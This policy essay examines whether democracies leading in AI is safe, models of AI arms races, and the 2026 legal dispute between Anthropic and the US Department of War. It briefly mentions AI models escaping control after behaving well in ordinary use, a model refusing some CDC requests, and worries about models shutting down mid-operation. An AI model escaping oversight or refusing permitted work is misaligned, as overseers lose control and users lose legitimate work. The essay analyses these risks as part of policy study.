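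Rapid technological progress makes this danger harder to correct. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while elections and legislatures keep to fixed schedules. At that rate, a four-year presidential term could bring forty years' worth of new technology, and voters would judge what the president did with it only at the end of the term.

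### The danger to other countries

The main reason to expect a democracy to be safe for other countries is democratic peace theory, which holds that democracies rarely if ever fight one another. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will be slow to agree to it. The political scientist Michael Doyle revived the idea in 1983, after a survey of modern wars showed no clear case of one between two secure liberal states. Other scholars add that democracies expect each other to compromise, as their politicians do at home. Sceptics reply that there were few democracies until recently, and that most of them had a common enemy for much of the twentieth century.

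Democratic peace theory applies only to pairs of democracies. Democracies fight other kinds of state about as often as anyone else does, and they sometimes start the war, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. The theory also covers only open wars. In 1954 the CIA secretly organised the overthrow of Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, so American voters had no chance to object. Voters mostly don't notice hacking and covert influence either, and AI makes both cheaper. China can therefore take no reassurance from the theory, and a democracy outside the American alliances can take less than it might seem.

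If Kant was right about why citizens hesitate, weapons that spare a country's own soldiers should make war easier to start. There is some evidence for this. During the bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that it didn't need the congressional approval normally required for hostilities lasting more than 60 days, partly because there were no American ground troops and little risk of American casualties. Congress never authorised the campaign, which lasted months. Jonathan Caverley, in *Democratic Militarism* (2014), argues that voters favour more aggressive policies when expensive equipment replaces soldiers and richer taxpayers pay for most of it.

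The evidence is mixed on whether autonomous weapons make war more likely. The risk of casualties didn't prevent the invasion of Iraq, and a government that can strike one target with a drone may see less need to send an army. Autonomous weapons might lead to more small conflicts without making large ones more common, though small conflicts can grow into large ones.

The United States already uses AI in war. According to WBUR (2026), the American military used Anthropic's AI in what the station calls the most consequential operation in the Middle East since the Iraq war. The OpenAI employee mentions reports that models were helping people select targets in Iran. Contractors also sell AI tools for both war and policing. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), journalists discuss such tools, including those of the surveillance company Flock and the models Claude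 and Grok, as a single trend at home and abroad.

Human refusal also protects foreigners. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning of five incoming American missiles, judged it a false alarm and didn't report it as an attack. Americans had as much reason as Russians to be glad of his decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI in charge of dangerous weapons could allow that kind of disobedience. It suggests that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in control.

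American courts and elections offer Chinese officials little reassurance. Those officials can't sue to stop an American cyberattack, and documents leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. Elections can also make American promises less reliable. President Obama agreed to a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and President Trump abandoned it in 2018. Even a Chinese leader who completely trusted the current American government would have to worry about the next one, particularly if the United States had a decisive advantage by then.

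Countries outside the American alliances have similar worries but lack a superpower's means of defence. The same leak revealed that the NSA had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and its state oil company, although Brazil was a democracy and no enemy of the United States. Rousseff postponed a state visit and told the United Nations that the spying broke international law, but she could do little else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries so that no one country controls them. That might reassure Japan or Germany, but it would do much less for Vietnam, which would be outside the group, or for a poor democracy with no data centres of its own.

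### Which replies survive automation

Those who defend a democratic lead in AI can reply that democracies find and correct their own abuses. Their best example is the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. From 2006 a secret court approved the collection under a law that let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued that every call record in the country was relevant because some might prove useful later.

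In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed the program to journalists. A federal privacy board later found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the program. Congress voted the next month to end it, leaving the records with the phone companies and requiring court approval for specific searches. By 2019 the NSA had ended that smaller program too.

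The press, a watchdog, a court and the legislature all did their jobs, and the government obeyed, which is hard to imagine in China. But the abuse lasted more than a decade, and some judges and members of Congress knew about it and let it continue. Three months before the leak, the director of national intelligence told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. The correction also mainly protected Americans, and Congress twice renewed a separate law that allows the NSA to spy on foreigners abroad.

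The press coverage and the appeals court ruling depended on Snowden. The OpenAI employee notes that the public might never have heard of the program without him, and worries about AI agents that would not leak or blow the whistle. If AI had been running the program, journalists might have had nothing to publish and the court nothing to rule on. The reply that democracies correct themselves holds for automated programs only if someone outside the chain of command can still find out what the government is doing, for example through inspectors with access to the AI systems' records.

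Defenders can also point out that power in the United States is divided. The states run elections, governors normally command the National Guard, and there are thousands of separate police forces. This protection could survive automation if each body controlled its own AI. It would be much weaker if they all bought the same models from two or three companies, because a single hidden loyalty in those models could affect all of them.

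Marshals who work for the executive branch enforce federal court orders, and a president who loses an election leaves partly because nobody would help him stay. If AI replaced the marshals and the soldiers, courts and elections could continue, but the president could ignore their results unless someone had built the AI to enforce them against him.

Unlike an autocracy, a democracy has a free press and independent courts to protect, and it can pass laws on government use of AI before it automates its police and army. This is a good reason to prefer that a democracy lead in AI, but a weaker reason to trust it, because it might not pass those laws in time.

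*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. It reasons that AI has no feelings for a ruler to exploit and no fear of punishment, so "machine loyalty" isn't real loyalty, and that automation will also create many unemployed, angry citizens. The argument applies equally to a president trying to become a dictator. But AI that disobeys a dictator won't necessarily obey anyone else. If rulers can't control their AI, the danger is loss of control instead of misuse, and the public is hardly safer.

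AI companies could also try to build refusal into the AI. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power has traditionally needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic makes the request. This is the most direct answer to the problem, since it would restore the check that automation removes. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that the document isn't really a constitution, because the company writes, interprets and enforces it and could rewrite it at any time. A model can also refuse only what it recognises as wrong, and an agent auditing one tax return may see no reason to refuse.

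The OpenAI employee is more hopeful, and argues that AI can scale up oversight of the government just as it can scale up surveillance. Dwarkesh doubts that the two will balance, because AI adds to whatever power people already have, and the government starts with the police and the army. If one model refuses, a government could also switch to another. Dwarkesh expects that open models will soon be good enough to take notes on a camera feed, and no company can withdraw a model that the government has already downloaded.

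## How rivalry between states could produce reckless deployment

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a state rushing a dangerous technology for fear of a rival. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test in July 1945, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). They had hurried because they thought Germany was building a bomb too. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about the German work, later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb."

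The Manhattan Project continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the first nuclear test, partly because the United States was still fighting Japan. Before the test, its physicists did at least check Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The worry about AI is that governments frightened of their rivals would deploy it without checking for such dangers.

### From fear to haste

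Testing takes time. If testers find a dangerous flaw, engineers have to fix it and test again in case the fix caused another. A country three months ahead of its rival loses a third of its lead with each month of testing.

How much risk a government will accept depends on what it expects to lose by coming second. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world." Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leaders who believe this may accept a sizeable chance of an accident to avoid what they see as certain defeat.

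Governments also have to guess how close the rival is. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what a model in a data centre can do. Even with missiles, governments have guessed badly. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own, and by 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4.

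Military planners have a reason to overestimate an enemy, since doing so wastes money, while underestimating one could lose a war. When both sides reason this way, each sees the other's haste as proof that its own fears were justified.

A government that fears a rival can save time by shortening its tests, or by putting a system into service while engineers are still finding faults in it. Both sides would gain from avoiding an accident, but the government may also stop sharing what it learns about safety, because a method for making a model reliable also helps a rival build a more useful one, and a published list of flaws helps an enemy attack. American physicists began concealing their results on nuclear fission around 1940, when a bomb started to look achievable.

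Each side then has to discover every danger for itself, and may hide the accidents that could have warned the other. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the real cause only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, applies this reasoning to AI in his essay "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", part of a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Brundage argues that fierce rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that companies already do so. Cutting corners does more damage as AI becomes more capable. A skipped test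 that might once have led to a faulty consumer product could now lead to a catastrophic security failure. He forecast that by 2027 AI would be able to do most economically valuable work done on a computer, and would make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier. He also thinks competition discourages governments from writing careful regulations, which take time.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues nearly the opposite in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous period comes before very advanced AI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals have or intend. In her view, a faster, more open race would shorten that period and give everyone a clearer idea of the risks. The missile gap supports her point about uncertainty. But her argument depends on the race being both fast and open, and the same fear that makes governments hurry also makes them secretive. A fast,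 secret race would have the dangers they both describe.

Rendall and colleagues distinguish three ways a race could go wrong for the country that starts it. The country could lose, provoke a war, or create AI that nobody can control. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third could happen even if the country wins.

### Deciding faster than the enemy

In war, states are under pressure to make individual decisions quickly, as well as to put systems into service early. Suppose two navies face each other with swarms of armed drones. If one navy's drones fire on their own and the other's wait for an operator's approval, the navy that waits will probably lose. Both might prefer to keep people in charge, but each has a reason to remove them if it expects the other to.

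People can also lose control of a decision while formally remaining part of it. An officer with a few seconds to approve each target can do little but trust the software. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries, which ran largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' operators had very little time to question the computer's output.

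Automated systems can also react to each other in ways that neither owner intended. On May 6, 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by hundreds of points within minutes, and the index recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A stock exchange can halt trading when this happens, but no one has similar authority over the armies of two rival states.

The worst case involves nuclear weapons. Several countries have given assurances that people will keep control of launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would stick to this. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. A weak state that is falling behind might see automation as the only way to keep its deterrent. AI systems are also vulnerable to manipulation, so an enemy might be able to trick one into detecting a nonexistent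 attack or missing a real one.

An AI race could make war more likely even if people kept control of every weapon. Since nobody can measure AI capabilities reliably, two governments could both expect to win a war. One of them might not know, for example, that the other had broken into its military networks. And a country that thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack first.

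In the same RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that such an advantage over a nuclear power is unlikely. The defender could use decoys, keep its systems off computer networks, or find other ways to deliver its weapons, and the attacker could never rehearse a first strike under real conditions. But Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders' beliefs are what matter in a crisis. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail would have as much reason to strike as if it were right.

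The pressure to remove people from military decisions is strongest in missile defence and cyberattacks, where speed matters most, and for drones whose radio links the enemy can jam. It is weaker when an army is planning to bomb a building next week and has time for a lawyer to check the plan. AI might also help by giving leaders better information or preventing decisions made in panic, but only if the system works well in a real crisis, which is very hard to test in advance.

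### A reason to weaken checks at home

Rivalry also gives a democratic government a reason to escape its own checks. Courts and legislatures take time, require officials to explain what they are doing, and can stop them. A government that believes it is in a race can describe this oversight as help for the enemy.

Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to win the AI race. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, has also stressed the need to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. Companies benefit from lighter regulation whether or not there is a race, so their warnings about China are weak evidence that one exists, though the warnings can still change policy if politicians believe them.

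In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that matches human abilities. The original Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP by 1944, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, but few members of Congress knew what they were paying for. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb nearly two weeks after he became president.

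A secret AI project on that scale would make both misuse and accidents more likely. Secrecy would hide new surveillance tools from people who might object to them, and unsafe models from outside researchers who might notice the danger. The new powers could also outlast the emergency. For example, a system built to search a country's messages for foreign spies could later be used to find the government's opponents.

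China might really be stealing American models, and a government can't debate every countermeasure in public. But the officials who decide how serious the threat is are often the ones who gain power from it. Because they can also keep the evidence secret, voters have no good way to tell whether an exception is necessary or just an excuse.

### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument about haste mathematically. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

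A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and D is the leader's margin over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only with a safety level below s − D, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The runner-up compares two options:

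- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s. The runner-up values that success at 1 − e, so it expects s(1 − e).
- If it overtakes by the smallest possible amount, its own AI works with a probability of almost s − D. It values that success at 1, so it expects almost s − D.

The runner-up gains by undercutting the leader's safety level to overtake it when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader has no reason to be less safe than this threshold, because it is already winning and would only add risk. It therefore chooses s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

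With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. The runner-up then expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from staying behind and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 from overtaking, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader tried to raise its safety to 0.8, the runner-up would expect 0.4 from staying behind and almost 0.5 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

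Capability and safety are on the same scale, so D = 0.3 means that the leader's margin is 30% of the capability it would give up by taking full precautions. If those precautions took six months, the two-month lead that Aschenbrenner fears would give a D of about 0.33, and with e = 1 the risk would be 67%. With the two-year lead he describes, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

The model therefore supports the argument for a lead that gives the leader time, but it supports reducing enmity just as much, since halving e lowers the risk as much as doubling D. Export controls that doubled both the American lead and the enmity would leave the risk unchanged. The formula has no term for the type of government. A democracy in the lead would take the same risks as an autocracy unless it minded losing less or minded a disaster more.

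Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random, anywhere between zero and some maximum. With a maximum of 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

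Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. A larger field is then more likely to contain a strong team that can win without skimping on precautions.

The risk also tends to rise when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has to cut its precautions. A team without this information can't tell whether a gamble would help. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

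This result can be reconciled with the missile gap, in which ignorance made the United States hurry. The teams in the model judge the odds correctly when they lack information, whereas the US Air Force wrongly believed that the United States was far behind the Soviet Union.

### What later models change

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two states, using a number m to set how decisive a lead in performance is. If one state's score is 0.3 higher, it wins 57% of the time when m is 1 and 86% of the time when m is 6. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model again gives the formula s = D/e.

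Luck generally makes a race safer, because states have less reason to cut precautions when doing so barely changes their odds of winning. It also weakens the finding about information. In one example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, states knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than each knowing only its own if m is above about 6, and safer if m is lower. They found that risk also rises when the loser's tests can cause a disaster, because each state then benefits less from its own caution.

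Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the model with history. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the United States could see that it was close behind. It hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December and succeeding in January. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because the researchers use them to illustrate it.

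The original model also assumes that a larger lead always makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which this isn't always true. States can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up, so a clear lead is safer than a tie. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it gambles on an immature system because it expects to lose otherwise. Catching up then lowers the risk because the state no longer needs to gamble.

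By this reasoning, pushing a hostile China slightly behind could be worse than leaving it level, while pushing it far behind could be safer than either. Nobody knows how large the gap must be before widening it reduces the risk. China has strong models but a shortage of chips, so it is also hard to say whether it would be a close rival or a distant one.

Stafford and his co-authors also found that better safety knowledge can increase the danger. Suppose a state won't deploy a weapon with a 30% chance of causing a disaster, but would deploy it if the chance were 15%. Research that halves the risk of using the weapon would raise the actual risk from zero to 15%. This can happen only while states are holding back. If they are already using the most dangerous version, making it safer reduces the danger.

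In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competing companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and the danger can grow as the gap widens.

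The outcome depends on how the danger compares with the rewards of speed. Let α be the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which its rival's progress reduces them. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing is worth the risk even when both companies race, so pacing can't last. If the danger is above (1 − g)α, a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so an unconditional race can't last. Between those levels, the companies could settle into either racing or pacing, depending on what each expects the other to do.

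With α = 2 and β = 1, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1 when safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it advances at nine-tenths of that speed. So in this model, faster safety research makes restraint possible at much lower levels of danger.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a company can see its rival's progress only after six months, and safety advances at half of top speed, the rival could secretly build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone responded. In the middle range of danger, pacing may last only if this delay is short enough. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers companies that can stop only permanently. Two such companies can race until disaster strikes if news that one has stopped reaches the other too slowly, but they would not if each could see the other stop immediately.

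These results reverse the advice about information in the 2013 model, in which each team chooses its level of safety only once. If a team cannot respond later, knowing that a rival is close can only frighten it. When both sides can keep adjusting, being able to see each other makes slowing down less risky.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed numbers. It models three companies during the period between AI that can automate programming and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, each puts half its computing power into making AI more capable, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint profits, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

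Gan separates two causes of the difference. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each wants the commercial prize for leading. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 12%, even with companies still ignoring part of the danger they caused. If companies instead took full account of the danger they caused but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. Because the two causes reinforce each other, there is no single correct way to calculate how much of the difference is due to each.

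Slowing down helps much less if only one company adopts the pace of the common rule. Its rivals then cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. More safety work also has a limited effect. If all companies raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, they would also put more into research, and the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%.

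The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies would use half their computing power for research, and set the strength of the competition to fit that. The useful results are therefore the comparisons between cases. When the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and the prize explains less of the difference. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, so it describes the race between companies better than the race between states. A government competing for power rather than profit might respond quite differently when a rival slows down.

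### What the models take for granted

All these models assume a trade-off between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the only way to be careful is to go slower. Gan assumes that extra months produce safety knowledge. If they didn't, a slower company would just be exposed to the danger for longer, and even the common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

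The assumption is sometimes wrong. An army gains nothing from a drone that attacks its own soldiers, and the training that made chatbots follow instructions also made them more useful. Competition can encourage this kind of safety work because customers and soldiers notice when a system fails. It offers much less reward for preventing disasters that are rare or would mostly harm other people. The assumption is therefore most plausible for the dangers that matter most here, such as a model that behaves well in ordinary use and escapes control later.

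The models also treat a disaster as equally bad for everyone in the race. But a failed weapon might mainly hurt the country that built it, which would give that country a stronger reason to test it. A state is also not a single player, since some American officials may want to slow down while others want to race, and the companies building the technology have their own aims.

Most of the models also assume that competitors know how dangerous their choices are, but real governments and companies disagree widely about this. Whoever thinks the danger is smallest will take the fewest precautions and is therefore more likely to finish first. If that competitor has underestimated the danger, a real race would be more dangerous than the models imply.

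## Whether the checks on a democratic government hold

People who want democracies to lead in AI trust courts, legislatures and the press to stop an elected government from misusing it. Critics doubt those checks will survive once AI can do the work of officials and soldiers. In 2026 a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gave both groups some evidence. The dispute concerned two of the uses critics fear most, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

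### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. By January 2026 Anthropic let the defence department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its terms had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do and couldn't alter or switch off a model it had delivered. The department didn't seem troubled by the exclusions, since it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

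In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Amodei explained in emails that existing laws weren't written with AI surveillance in mind, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On January 9 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

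Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, to take Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

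Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave agencies that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a memo in which his under secretary, Emil Michael, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

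OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break on February 27. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It planned to enforce these limits by running its models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety software on them and involving staff with security clearances. The published wording barred the AI from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so the department could loosen the limit by changing its policy. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater".

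After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a term in early March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The term goes further than current law and comes close to one of the exclusions for which the department was punishing Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits, both on March 9. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026), she called it an "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on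 nearly all its claims and made the block permanent.

The government can't punish a company for criticising it, so Lin asked whether Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. Michael's memo was direct evidence that it was, because he wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin found that it hadn't proved this. The two exclusions had been in place for two years, and nobody had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

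Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before penalising it. The law she applied defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. It allows exclusion only if less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and the record didn't show that the department had considered any. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into delivered models through a back door. It was also discussing sensitive uses of Mythos with the company, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

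The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, took a very different view of the other designation and on April 8 declined to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the department gets vital AI "during an active military conflict."

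On September 25 the same court upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models" shutting down during an operation. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

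The courts may have differed partly because they were judging different measures. Lin was reviewing a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies, as well as a designation. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing Claude's exclusion from the department's own supply chain, where a buyer has the strongest claim to choose. But the courts also disagreed about how far to trust officials who cite national security, and that disagreement will matter in any later case about government AI.

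Neither case is over. The government said it would appeal Lin's August ruling, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Its earlier appeal, against the March injunction, was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case it had lost. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

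Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Meanwhile, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors, but the department can keep Claude out of its own systems.

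### Who should decide how an army uses AI

The government has a serious argument that doesn't depend on sabotage. Voters elect the president, and Congress makes the laws that bind the armed forces. If a supplier's terms can rule out operations that the law allows, a few executives such as Amodei gain a power over war that no voter gave them. People who like Anthropic's two exclusions might feel differently about a company that refused to let its AI help defend Taiwan. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over military operations, and that objection would apply even more strongly to a company with a monopoly on the best AI.

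Government lawyers also argued at a July 30 hearing, reported live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), that inspectors can't take apart a large AI model to check it against the specification, as they can with a rifle. Every new version could contain restrictions that the supplier hasn't disclosed. The lawyers cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but a similar refusal in combat could cost lives.

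The lawyers also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Nothing in the record shows that Anthropic tried to interfere, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, filed a brief on the government's side. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

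These are good reasons for the department to buy from someone else, but poor reasons to stop a shipbuilder from using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's announcement would have done. Anthropic had offered to help the department switch suppliers, and Lin said the department was free to do so. The worry about hidden restrictions also applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models.

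The argument for leaving the choice to elected officials also depends on adequate laws. Agencies can already buy location data without a warrant, and the executive branch's lawyers usually decide what the law permits before any court does. A court may not reject their reading until years later, as happened with the NSA's phone records program. The government is right that a company shouldn't write the rules for surveillance and war, but "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where Congress hasn't set any.

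### What each check did

Lin blocked the measures quickly, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government didn't ask for an emergency stay. Her ruling protected a company from punishment but didn't limit what the department may do with another supplier's AI. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Lin didn't decide whether a company's choices about how people use its technology count as protected speech. Anthropic won its free speech claim because it had argued in public, so a company that quietly refused might have a weaker case.

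Anthropic's refusal delayed the department and cost it money but didn't take away its access to advanced AI. MeriTalk reports that Michael said in June the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, and that OpenAI's and Google's models were replacing Claude on classified networks. Acting in a personal capacity, employees of both companies had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers took over its work. A supplier's refusal is a much better check if no rival has a comparable model, or if several suppliers insist on the same limit.

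Federal officials mostly did as they were told. Within days of Trump's post, agencies were blocking Claude and cancelling contracts. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP", and the reason given was "per POTUS" (the president). Lin later ruled against eight agencies for cutting their ties with the company. Cancelling software is a small request, so this is weak evidence of how many officials would help to spy on the president's opponents. It does suggest that officials put up little resistance to orders that look routine, as a request to connect two databases can.

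Publicity both helped and hurt Anthropic. The public learned from news reports in January and February what the two sides disagreed about, but the department then cited the publicity as a reason not to trust the company. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The press relies on insiders who are willing to talk, and other suppliers have now seen that talking can hurt their standing with the department.

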